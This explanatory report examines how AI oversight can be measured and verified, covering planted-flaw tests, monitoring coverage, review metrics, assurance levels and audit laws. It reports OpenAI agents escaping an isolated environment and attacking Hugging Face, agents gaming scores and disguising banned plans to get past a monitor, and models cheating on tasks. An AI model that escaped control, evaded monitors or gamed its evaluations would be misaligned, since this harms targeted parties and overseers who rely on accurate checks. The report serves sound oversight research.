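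The short evaluation was also valuable. If Larkfield's engineers can reproduce the five flaws, those flaws are real, regardless of how many planted flaws the team missed. The team's low detection rate is a reason to expect that the model has other flaws the team didn't find.

If both teams had been testing the same model, the five flaws would be ones that the long evaluation had missed, and its score of nine out of ten would mostly mean that Larkfield had planted the wrong kinds of flaw. Ten planted flaws are also too few to measure a team's detection rate precisely. A team that finds only 70% of planted flaws in the long run has about a 15% chance of finding at least nine out of ten.

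### Reporting standards

Most published evaluations come with no detection rate, so readers have to judge the search from the developer's description of it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria for what that description should contain. They cover benchmark tests of chemical and biological skills, and 23 outside experts commented on them. (Some of the people who wrote the standard work for METR and SecureBio, which stand to benefit if developers disclose more.)

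STREAM asks developers to report, for example, which version of a model they tested, which safeguards were switched on, how they tried to get the best performance, and how well people do on the same test. It also asks them to state what score would rule out a danger and whether they chose that score before the test, so that readers can tell whether it was chosen to fit the result. In one of STREAM's sample answers, the developer has registered in advance that a score below 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill.

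A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. None of the criteria measures the hours spent on testing, and the closest covers how long people had to interpret the results before release. The score measures only the quality of the report. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a company could meet the standard with a badly flawed test, as long as it disclosed enough for outsiders to notice the flaws. If some details are too dangerous to publish, a company can show them to an independent body and include that body's statement in the report instead.

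Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the criteria to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reed and colleagues picked these reports, which all predate STREAM, because they were among the most detailed of their time. For each of 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion in full or in part. No report met any of the other seven, which included giving example questions, describing in full how the developer prompted the model, and stating what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong.

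The o3 report shows how such details can change a result. OpenAI used a multiple-choice version of a virology test in which only one answer counted, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. A reader could reasonably have concluded that o3 was no better at virology. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on its recommended version, which asks for every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. SecureBio published that recommendation after the o3 report, so OpenAI couldn't have followed it. Spending more hours on the easier version would probably have given the same 59%.

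### What evaluators had covered before the Hugging Face attack

An incident is the most direct evidence that oversight missed something. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated environment, found an unauthorised way to communicate and attacked Hugging Face for several days. Hundreds of them eventually took part, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

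Evaluators had already considered the general danger. In February and March, METR assessed four developers, including OpenAI, and one of the risks it studied was that AI agents might be deployed in ways their developers did not intend. In June, it published a pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone counting the risks considered and the models tested would have given oversight at OpenAI some credit for both.

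Outside groups did less testing of the barriers themselves. METR published its attack on Anthropic's monitoring in March, but did not publish its equivalent test of OpenAI's monitoring, which found "a number of novel vulnerabilities", until 22 October, three months after the incident. An earlier test might have exposed the weakness that mattered in July, or it might have found different ones. OpenAI's staff may also have tested the barriers without publishing the results.

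It would be unfair to judge the evaluators on this one case. A better measure is the share of serious flaws they missed, calculated as the number revealed by incidents divided by the total number found. If evaluators had caught nine similarly serious flaws before July, the Hugging Face case would make the share 10%, compared with 100% if they had caught none. Nobody outside the companies can calculate this share, because developers rarely publish the flaws they fixed in time. The measure also leaves out flaws that nobody has found yet.

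OpenAI could still turn the incident into a planted-flaw test. It could have some agents attempt a harmless imitation of the escape without warning the staff who watch the monitors. It could then record how many attempts the staff catch and how long they take to notice each one.

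## What should be counted when AI systems do the checking?

Software already does most of the monitoring of AI agents at Anthropic. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. One automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and another reviews the transcripts afterwards. The second monitor flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

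Suppose each of the 50 takes an hour to read. That comes to 50 hours a week, slightly more than one full-time job, while the agents run for about 5 million hours (30,000 × 24 × 7). Anthropic would have about 36 seconds of human reading for every 1,000 agent-hours. This leaves out the checking engineers do when they supervise agents and review their code, but it shows that a total of 50 hours means little without the amount of work it covers.

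When people wrote all the code, a reviewer's hours were a rough guide to how much she had checked, because there was a limit to how fast her colleagues could write. AI agents produce far more for her to check, and they can check each other's work without adding to anyone's hours. A company whose reviewers work the same hours as last year might therefore be checking a much smaller share of its work, or a larger one.

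Human review also becomes the slowest step. If an engineer needs four hours to write a change and a colleague needs one hour to review it, review takes 20% of the total time. If AI cuts the writing to 24 minutes, review takes 71%, and a manager who wants to go faster has little else to cut. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

### Three replacements for hours

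The monitored share is the fraction of AI activity that a monitor examines. The alert-reading share is the fraction of the monitor's alerts that a person reads. Review time per unit is the hours people spend reviewing divided by the amount of AI work. A company could measure that work in code changes, transcripts or agent-hours.

Here are all three for Larkfield in a year when its AI output grows tenfold and its reviewers' hours double.

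| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written code changes | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Changes a monitor examined | 6,000 | 100,000 |
| Monitored share | 60% | 100% |
| Alerts | 500 | 8,000 |
| Alerts a person read | 400 | 2,000 |
| Alert-reading share | 80% | 25% |
| Human review hours | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Review time per change | 12 minutes | 2.4 minutes |

Review time per change has fallen by 80%, even though Larkfield can truthfully announce that it has doubled human review and now monitors everything. The average also doesn't show how reviewers spent the time. They might have skimmed all 100,000 changes for 2.4 minutes each, or read 20,000 properly and never opened the rest, so Larkfield should also publish how many changes a person opened.

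The monitored share depends on what the company counts as activity. Anthropic's 100% seems to cover only the agents on its most-used platform, so it wouldn't reveal a gap anywhere else. OpenAI has said it aims to monitor all workloads connected to tools. That is a sensible boundary, because tools let a model act rather than just write, but it is a goal rather than the share OpenAI monitors now. "Monitored" can also mean anything from a keyword filter to a model that reads the whole transcript.

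A company can raise its alert-reading share by making the monitor less sensitive. If Larkfield's monitor had raised only 2,500 alerts in 2027, the same 2,000 readings would have given a share of 80%. Anthropic's share is only about 0.05%, but the extra automated review picks out the cases that seem most urgent, and many of the others may be harmless. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the monitor flags one or two transcripts in every 1,000. If that rate and the weekly alert total describe the same transcripts, the monitor checks 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and a person reads one in every one to two million through this route.

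Anthropic also reported blocking about one in 47,000 of the more than 1 billion agent decisions it analysed in August, or at least 21,000. The alert-reading share should include these blocked decisions too, because a person who read some of them could find out whether the monitor was stopping real problems or blocking harmless ones.

Computing power is a possible fourth measure, since a larger token budget improves agents' scores on some tests and could presumably make a monitor more thorough. Anthropic reported that in one week in July, about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development went to safety work, or 12% of the compute for the AI-driven part. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes this as compute for "safety monitoring", but Mint and Business Today describe it as safety work in general, which would include research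 that involves no checking. Business Today adds that Anthropic considers the estimates conservative and compute an imperfect measure.

### What happened to review when output doubled

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of doubling their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect.

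Pull requests per active developer rose from about 21 a month to 44. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per human reviewer roughly doubled. Software did most of the extra checking.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
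| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives the change in counts. For every 100 pull requests before the change, 39 got a written human comment and 11 got no human review. By the end, those 100 had grown to 310, of which about 65 got a comment and 99 got no human review. A company that counted only its substantive reviews could have reported a two-thirds increase, even though the number of pull requests with no human review grew ninefold. The typical pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so review per line fell further than review per request.

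It's less clear that this did any harm. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. People also kept reviewing AI-written code, leaving about 9% more comments on it than on other code, after adjusting for author, month and size. He and colleagues take the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that their measures miss security incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. Counting reversals also misses flaws that nobody has noticed. The company was unusually keen on AI and doesn't develop frontier models, so results may differ at companies that do.

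### The metrics Chan and colleagues propose

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for AI developers. Several track the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Larkfield's gap could have grown in 2027 even though its reviewers worked twice as many hours, because there was ten times as much to check.

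These six bear most directly on oversight:

| Metric | What it measures | Data needed | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight red-teaming | Share of staged sabotage attempts that the company's oversight systems catch | A sealed copy of the research environment, models told or trained to misbehave, logs of attempts and detections | Low to moderate |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run, and the oversight people exercised | Staff surveys, perhaps attached to the sign-off for each decision | Low to moderate |
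| Researcher time allocation | Share of researchers' time on each activity, including reviewing AI output | Software that classifies what is on their screens | Moderate |
| Oversight retrospectives | Share of AI-made outputs with defects, by level of review | A random sample of outputs, with the type of review, the defects and when they came to light | Low to moderate |
| Subversion incidents | Number and severity of real attempts by AI systems to undermine research | Monitoring systems and incident records | Low to moderate |
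| Permission lists | Actions AI systems may take, and the human approval each one needs | Access rules from every team | Moderate to high |

Time allocation is the closest of these to a count of hours, and dividing review hours by the amount of AI output would give review time per unit. Chan and colleagues caution that screen time doesn't capture mental effort. The retrospectives go further by connecting review to results. If Larkfield found defects in 2% of the changes people had read closely and 6% of those they had only approved, it would have some evidence that close reading helps, provided the two groups of changes were similar to begin with. Permission lists are easier to compile but may not match practice, since a human approval can be perfunctory.

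Companies would hold nearly all of this data. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting of subversion incidents and AI's part in high-stakes decisions, possibly as industry-wide totals. Outside groups could write the time-tracking software and design the surveys. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes current evidence about the automation of AI research as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

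### Automated researchers

Supporters of automation can point to an August 2026 study in which AI agents did safety research as well as checking. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of smaller models, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

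For each behaviour, four agents surveyed earlier research, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor, also built on Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied the answers of a stronger model. Training took about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks without showing the agents the test questions. It disqualified the model if its general abilities had clearly got worse.

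The best methods reduced all ten behaviours. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never been scored on, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers. The ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

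However, Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents could keep trying for two days. The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. For three of the seven behaviours, no human idea scored above zero once the test of general abilities was applied, and a second try might have fixed some of those ideas. The study is therefore good evidence that agents can find useful methods quickly when a benchmark already exists, but weak evidence that they have better ideas than people.

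It also shows why people couldn't have done all the checking. The agents produced 1,601 methods, and reading just the short papers, at half an hour each, would take about 800 hours. Instead, another monitor went through the record of every attempt, including the agents' reasoning, and Opus 4.8 confirmed cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, the agent had rerun the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In eight, it had tried to disguise a banned plan to get it past the monitor that approved proposals. None of the cheating attempts became a winning method.

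### Wider coverage or shared blind spots?

The main argument for automated checking is that it can cover more of the work. Suppose 1,000 of Larkfield's 100,000 changes contain a serious flaw. Reviewers who read a random 5% of the changes and spot 80% of the flaws in them will find about 40. A monitor that reads every change will find 600, even if it spots only 60% of the flaws. Chan and colleagues add that AI agents leave logs and written reasoning that make their work easier to audit than a person's, and that a company can watch agents continuously, which would be unacceptable for employees.

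If a second checker misses 40% of flaws independently of the first, it will leave only 160 of the 400 flaws the monitor missed. If it's a copy of the same model, it may miss nearly all 400. Suppose the model can't recognise 100 of them, perhaps because it made the same mistake when it wrote the code. More copies won't find any of those 100, but the reviewers should find about four in their random 5% sample. Even one could be enough to alert Larkfield to the whole category.

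Chen and colleagues' figure of 2.4% has this weakness, because the same model, Opus 4.8, did the research and judged whether it had cheated. If it doesn't classify some trick as cheating, the true rate is higher. They acknowledge that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection and that an agent that tried harder could tamper with the scoring. Using another company's model as the checker might help, although models trained on similar data could still share some weaknesses.

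Automated checks can also fail because of how people designed them. All ten winning methods made their models worse at following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Yet all ten passed the test of general abilities, because its 200 questions could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues point out that the test can rule out a collapse but can't show that abilities are unchanged. No single result was conclusive, but ten declines out of ten are hard to put down to chance, and someone comparing the results would notice the pattern.

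The disagreement is therefore partly about which flaws matter most. Automated checking seems clearly better for common flaws someone has already described, but Chen and colleagues' agents would have had no target without a benchmark.

### The human time that still needs reporting

People do some of the work before any monitor runs. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand before accepting each benchmark. An hour of this inspection affects every later result that depends on the benchmark, so a company should report it separately from hours spent reading alerts.

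The count should also separate reviews that produced a written comment or a decision from silent approvals. The typical reviewer at the company studied by He and colleagues kept writing comments on about three pull requests a month, while her silent approvals roughly doubled. A single total would have shown this as a large increase in review. Decisions to start a training run or release a model should be counted separately, because an hour spent on one of them can matter more than a hundred hours spent on routine code.

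The most important thing to count is probably the time people spend reading randomly chosen transcripts that no monitor flagged. Finding what the monitor misses requires reading these transcripts, because alerts can only show how often it raises a false alarm. If a reviewer reads 300 of them and finds nothing wrong, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all unflagged transcripts contain a problem she would recognise.

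That is a weak assurance at Anthropic's scale. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 transcripts without finding a problem. At five minutes each, that takes 2,500 hours, and up to 5,000 bad transcripts could still get through in a week with 50 million. Random reading is therefore best for finding fairly common problems that the monitor doesn't recognise. Planted-flaw tests would probably reveal more per hour about rare problems, and a company should also report the time people spend on these tests.

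## How can reported oversight work be verified?

A company can inflate the hours of testing or review it reports unless someone else has a record that could contradict it. Most published figures come from only one side, but OpenAI and METR each published how long METR's work on the o3 evaluation took, so readers could see that the two accounts roughly agreed.

### Records that could prove the work

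Evaluations leave many records. Whoever holds a record can usually falsify it, but the other party often has evidence that would reveal the change.

| Record | Who holds it | How someone could falsify it | What would expose that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timesheets | Evaluator | Enter waiting time as testing | Access logs and transcripts with no activity in those hours |
| Access logs | Developer | Count a log-in as access when permissions were missing, or delete failed requests | The evaluator's error messages and emails asking for help |
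| Model queries and compute used | Developer, with copies of the queries at the evaluator | Charge the developer's own tests to the evaluator's account, or leave a script running to look busy | A comparison of the two copies, query by query |
| Dated test results | Evaluator | Backdate a test, or report only the best of several runs | A digital fingerprint deposited on the day, or a rerun of some tests |
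| Interview lists | Both | List a group briefing as ten interviews | Calendar entries, or private questions to a few of the people listed |
| Drafts and redactions | Both | Ask for changes by phone, so that no draft shows them | A comparison of the first full draft with the published text, and a log of calls |

A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing even one character gives a different string. An evaluator could send an outsider the hash of her results on the day of a test, without revealing the results, and later prove she hadn't altered them. The hash wouldn't show whether she had run the test five times and kept the best score. To rule that out, she would also have to register her planned tests in advance.

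Evaluators can also work the hours reported but test a version of the model that differs from the one the company releases, if that is what the company gives them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors build statistical signatures of the models they test and check whether the deployed models match them.

None of these records proves that anyone worked carefully. Thousands of queries may come from a script that ran overnight. An evaluator may also spend a day reading a safety case on paper and leave no trace in the logs, so a gap doesn't prove that she did nothing, but it is a reason to ask what she was doing.

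### A check with two ledgers

These records would be more useful if the developer and the evaluator kept separate ledgers and a third party compared a sample of the entries. The scheme described here is hypothetical.

The developer and the evaluators each keep a ledger with one line per evaluator per day. The developer records whether the evaluator's account worked. The evaluator records whether she had what she needed, how many hours she spent on the assessment and what she did. Every Friday, both sides send the reviewer a hash of their ledger so that neither can change it later unnoticed. When the work ends, the reviewer picks lines at random, compares the two versions, and opens the underlying logs, transcripts and emails for those lines only.

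Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, gives five people from an evaluator called Northmoor access for 20 working days. At one line per person per day, that makes 100 lines. Larkfield records usable access on all 100 in its ledger, and Northmoor records work on 76 in its own. The reviewer picks 20 lines.

| Lines | Larkfield's ledger | Northmoor's ledger | Underlying records |
|---|---|---|---|
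| 14 | Access | Worked | Queries and saved transcripts |
| 4 | Access | No usable access | Log-ins followed by permission errors |
| 1 | Access | Did not work | Account fine, evaluator on leave |
| 1 | Access | Worked | No queries, documents opened or interviews |

Four of the 20 lines had no usable access, so the best estimate is that Larkfield delivered 80 person-days of usable access, not 100. Because the sample is so small, the true figure could be roughly 60 to 93, and the reviewer would probably check more lines before accusing anyone. Larkfield may have made an honest mistake, because its software recorded successful log-ins but ignored the errors that followed.

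The single line in the last row is a harder case because the two ledgers agree, and only the underlying records suggest that Northmoor may have padded its hours. Larkfield had no reason to object, since a higher total makes it look generous. Northmoor also gains from a higher total if it bills by the day. Comparing ledgers therefore works best when the two sides want different totals, as they might if the evaluator takes no payment and is pressing for more access.

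At half an hour a line, the check takes the reviewer ten hours, less than 2% of the roughly 600 hours that Northmoor says it worked. Larkfield and Northmoor would also have to spend a few minutes a day on their ledgers.

### What an auditor can conclude at each level

The reviewer still has to trust that Larkfield hasn't tampered with its server logs. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much an auditor has to trust the company.

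| Level | Length and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; customer-style access to several versions of a model, some internal information | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Most of what the company tells her |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial view of the model's internals, unredacted safety cases, staff interviews | The company's own tests gave the same results when the auditor repeated them, and it followed its release procedure | That the areas she sampled are typical, and that nobody is actively deceiving her |
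| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and any process | The company has had no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, checks on hardware, inspections at short notice | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it is trying hard to evade them | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat or broken well-studied cryptography |

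An auditor at the two lower levels can find mistakes but is less likely to find fraud. At AAL-1 she might notice that a safeguard plainly doesn't work, but she would probably miss a gap between the company's documents and what its staff do. At AAL-2 she could find that gap in the areas she examined, but she couldn't rule out a second, undisclosed system. AAL-4 is meant for cases such as a treaty between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

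Brundage and colleagues recommend at least AAL-1 for all frontier AI, and think the most advanced developers should aim for AAL-2 soon. In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was already achievable and that AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in it. They were much less sure about the other two levels, which they thought might be possible during 2027.

The length of an evaluation doesn't alone determine its assurance level. Apollo's three days with GPT-6 Astra are too short even for AAL-1. Its four months inside OpenAI are long enough for AAL-2, but an AAL-2 auditor has to assume that its sample is typical, which is hard when OpenAI approves the list of employees Apollo can talk to.

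The levels also affect how well anyone could check a pledge of compute. An AAL-2 auditor would see records of how a company allocates its chips, so she could have compared Superalignment's budget with the promised 20%. But Brundage and colleagues think claims about compute use will probably have to be taken on trust at the lower levels, because tracking it reliably is technically difficult. The auditor could therefore have found a shortfall only if the company had recorded it honestly.

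If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. An evaluator who was refused the logs of a training run would then count the refusal against the company, instead of writing that she couldn't assess the matter.

### What OpenAI's assurances for GPT-5 could establish

Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR gave the company an "assurance checklist" covering matters that METR couldn't settle by testing the model. METR wrote in its *Progress Report* (2025) that OpenAI's answers made it more confident that the measured capabilities and monitoring results were not misleading.

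In addition to the attestations, METR used AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning. The review caught many cases of the model cheating on tasks and helped METR conclude that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose. The attestations were most useful where METR had no such evidence, but METR was also least able to notice an incorrect one there.

The public knows even less about what OpenAI attested to. Lucas Sato, replying for METR to a question on LessWrong, listed what METR had redacted from its report, and the list included the specific language of the checklist. He added that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions. That may well be true, but the wording of an attestation matters a great deal. "None of our internal results contradict yours" is a strong claim. "The evaluation team is not aware of internal results that contradict yours" could be true even if another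 team had found some. (Both sentences are invented.)

An attestation is more reassuring if a company with a problem would be likely to refuse to sign it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company's internal results contradict the evaluator's, and that a company with no such results always signs. If a company with contradictory results would refuse half the time, a signature lowers the chance of a contradiction from 20% to 11%. If it would refuse only one time in ten, the chance falls only to 18%. A company with contradictory results might sign because it is lying or because the person who signs hasn't asked the right colleague.

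Attestations are still better than no statement, because they give the evaluator a specific claim to compare with later evidence, such as a leak or an incident. A named executive also has more reason to check the facts before signing an attestation than before answering a question on the phone. Publishing the exact wording would make attestations much more effective, because former employees and rival researchers could then recognise a false one.

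### Redactions and silent exits

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its note on independence describes METR's terms with the companies in unusual detail. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. METR combined this material in a public report that the companies had no right to approve. They received a draft a week before publication, and in response to their comments METR made small edits for accuracy and added some information.

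In the redaction statement that opens the report, METR says that no company removed information important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. But METR decided what was important, which it calls a subjective judgement, and it acknowledges that companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims. The public record therefore contains general conclusions but lacks some of the details that would make them vivid. For example, a reader might learn that monitoring at some companies had gaps without learning about the incident that exposed one.

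The option to leave silently could cause a bigger bias. Any company could withdraw, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not disclose that the company had taken part. So outsiders can't tell whether a fifth company started and left.

Suppose ten developers join an exercise like this and four of them have a serious weakness. If two of those four leave after seeing their private reports, the public report will cover eight developers, and two of them, or 25%, will have the weakness, compared with 40% of the original ten. The public report would also undercount the evaluators' work. If they spent 30 person-days on each developer, they worked 300 in total, but the report would account for only 240.

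Some of METR's choices favoured the companies as well. It didn't contest every redaction, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Each choice is easy to defend, particularly in a pilot that depended on the companies' goodwill, but together they make the four companies look more alike than they may be. As a result, a developer that gave METR excellent access gets little public credit for it.

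METR stands by its conclusions and wants clearer disclosure standards for future assessments. It could remove much of the bias by stating how many companies began the process and how many passages each one redacted, without naming the companies or revealing the redacted text.

The better publication terms also didn't cover all of METR's work. METR reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and it states at the top of the post that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text.

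### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice has the most specific reporting duties, although it binds only the companies that sign it. A signatory sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model that could pose a systemic risk. The report must describe how the company ran its evaluations and what access and other resources it gave its own testers and any outside ones. The Code treats time as something evaluators need, so a signatory should presumably disclose how long testers had access, but it doesn't have to count the hours they worked. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

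Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could therefore ask a developer for the access logs behind a claim about outside testing, whereas no American evaluator has a comparable power.

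Illinois will be the first American state to require audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the otherwise similar laws in California and New York have no such requirement. The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

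The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. Her report must list the people who worked on the audit and their conflicts of interest, and describe the method and the nature of the information they reviewed. It doesn't have to state how long they spent, so the same five names could be listed whether the audit took two days or two months.

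However, the Act could make a promise of evaluator time enforceable. A large developer must publish a safety framework that includes how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and the auditor checks whether the developer complied with it. If Larkfield wrote into its framework that outside evaluators would spend 200 person-days on every major model, the auditor would have to find out whether they did. Larkfield could avoid this by writing only that it uses outside experts where appropriate. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

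A federal standard could eventually replace the Illinois rules for companies that choose to follow it. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, the standard would have to match the state's audit requirement and its incident reporting rules.

California passed two laws on auditors in September 2026, but neither requires an AI developer to hire one. Under SB 813, a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organisations", which would assess the risks of AI systems. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires these organisations to report every year on their standards, methods, and any relevant changes in governance or funding, but not on what they did at any particular company. A developer would still have some reason to hire one, because a court could consider the audit as evidence in a lawsuit over harm from the model.

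AB 1405 regulates people who audit AI systems for compliance with state law. From 2029 they must register. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), their report to the client must state the scope of the audit, anything within that scope that they didn't assess, and any material gaps in their evidence or access. They must keep the documents that support their results for at least ten years. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's standards instead. The report would be very useful to outsiders, but the law requires auditors to give it only to the client.

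| Law or code | Evaluator time | Access | Scope | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Probably the window, not hours | Yes | Yes | AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Nature of the information reviewed | Method of the audit | The state and the public, with redactions |
| California SB 813 | No | No | General methods only | State agency and legislature |
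| California AB 1405 | No | Material gaps | Yes, including what the auditor left out | The client |

None of the four requires anyone to publish the hours worked. A state agency could ask for them through regulations, without new legislation, and California's agency can adopt regulations under AB 1405.

### Confidentiality, cost and who chooses the auditor

Companies have good reasons to keep some of the evidence private. Test results may contain instructions for an attack, and a description of a monitoring system could help someone evade it. A list of interviewees could expose an employee to retaliation. This worry is realistic because OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had dealt with outside organisations.

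These reasons apply much less to a count of hours. A rival would learn little from knowing that six evaluators spent 300 hours on cyberattacks and 40 on interviews. Hours for an unreleased model might reveal its launch date, but the company could publish them after the release. It could show the raw logs only to the reviewer, on its own premises. Illinois already allows developers to restrict auditors' note-taking and copying, so an auditor there may not be able to take the detailed evidence away.

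Redactions are harder to check because the company that wants to hide a passage usually also decides whether it is sensitive. In Illinois the developer redacts the audit report and must describe and justify what it removed. Anthropic has proposed a law with a stronger check, summarised in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). An outside evaluator with no stake in hiding the redacted passages would read the full version of a company's risk report and publish a judgement on whether the redactions were appropriate and whether they mattered. Readers still wouldn't see those passages, but the evaluator could also publish concerns about how the company behaved during the review.

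Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000–$600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. For any company that the Illinois audit rule covers, $1 million is at most 0.2% of revenue. If an evaluator costs $500,000 for a 220-day year, $1 million pays for 440 person-days, slightly less than the maximum Apollo's team could have worked in its four months at OpenAI. Finding enough qualified people will probably be harder than paying them.

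Who pays the auditor matters more. In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The fee can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The Act's definitions don't specify what counts as a financial interest, so it's unclear whether Accenture's business with Anthropic would rule out Faculty as Anthropic's auditor. California's SB 813 also lets verifiers charge market-rate fees to the companies they assess. An auditor under either law could still worry about losing next year's contract over a harsh report.

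Brundage and colleagues think letting companies choose their own auditors has caused repeated problems in other industries. They want progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026, and at AAL-3 they would require someone other than the audited company to pay. They also mention a benchmark from other fields, under which a client threatens an audit firm's independence if it supplies more than 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. Frontier AI may have too few companies for auditors to stay under that limit. Six developers signed the White House Accord, and a firm that earned all its fees equally from those six would get about 17% from each.

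An evaluator that refuses payment can still depend on the companies it assesses. METR takes no money for its assessments, but it acknowledges that its need for good relations with companies influenced how it designed the *Frontier Risk Report*. A regulator could reduce evaluators' dependence on companies for both fees and goodwill by charging every large developer a levy, choosing the evaluators itself and guaranteeing their access by law. Developers could reasonably object that the regulator might choose poor evaluators or ones who can't keep a secret. The regulator could let a company reject a proposed evaluator for a stated reason, such as work for a competitor, and could publish the number of rejections.
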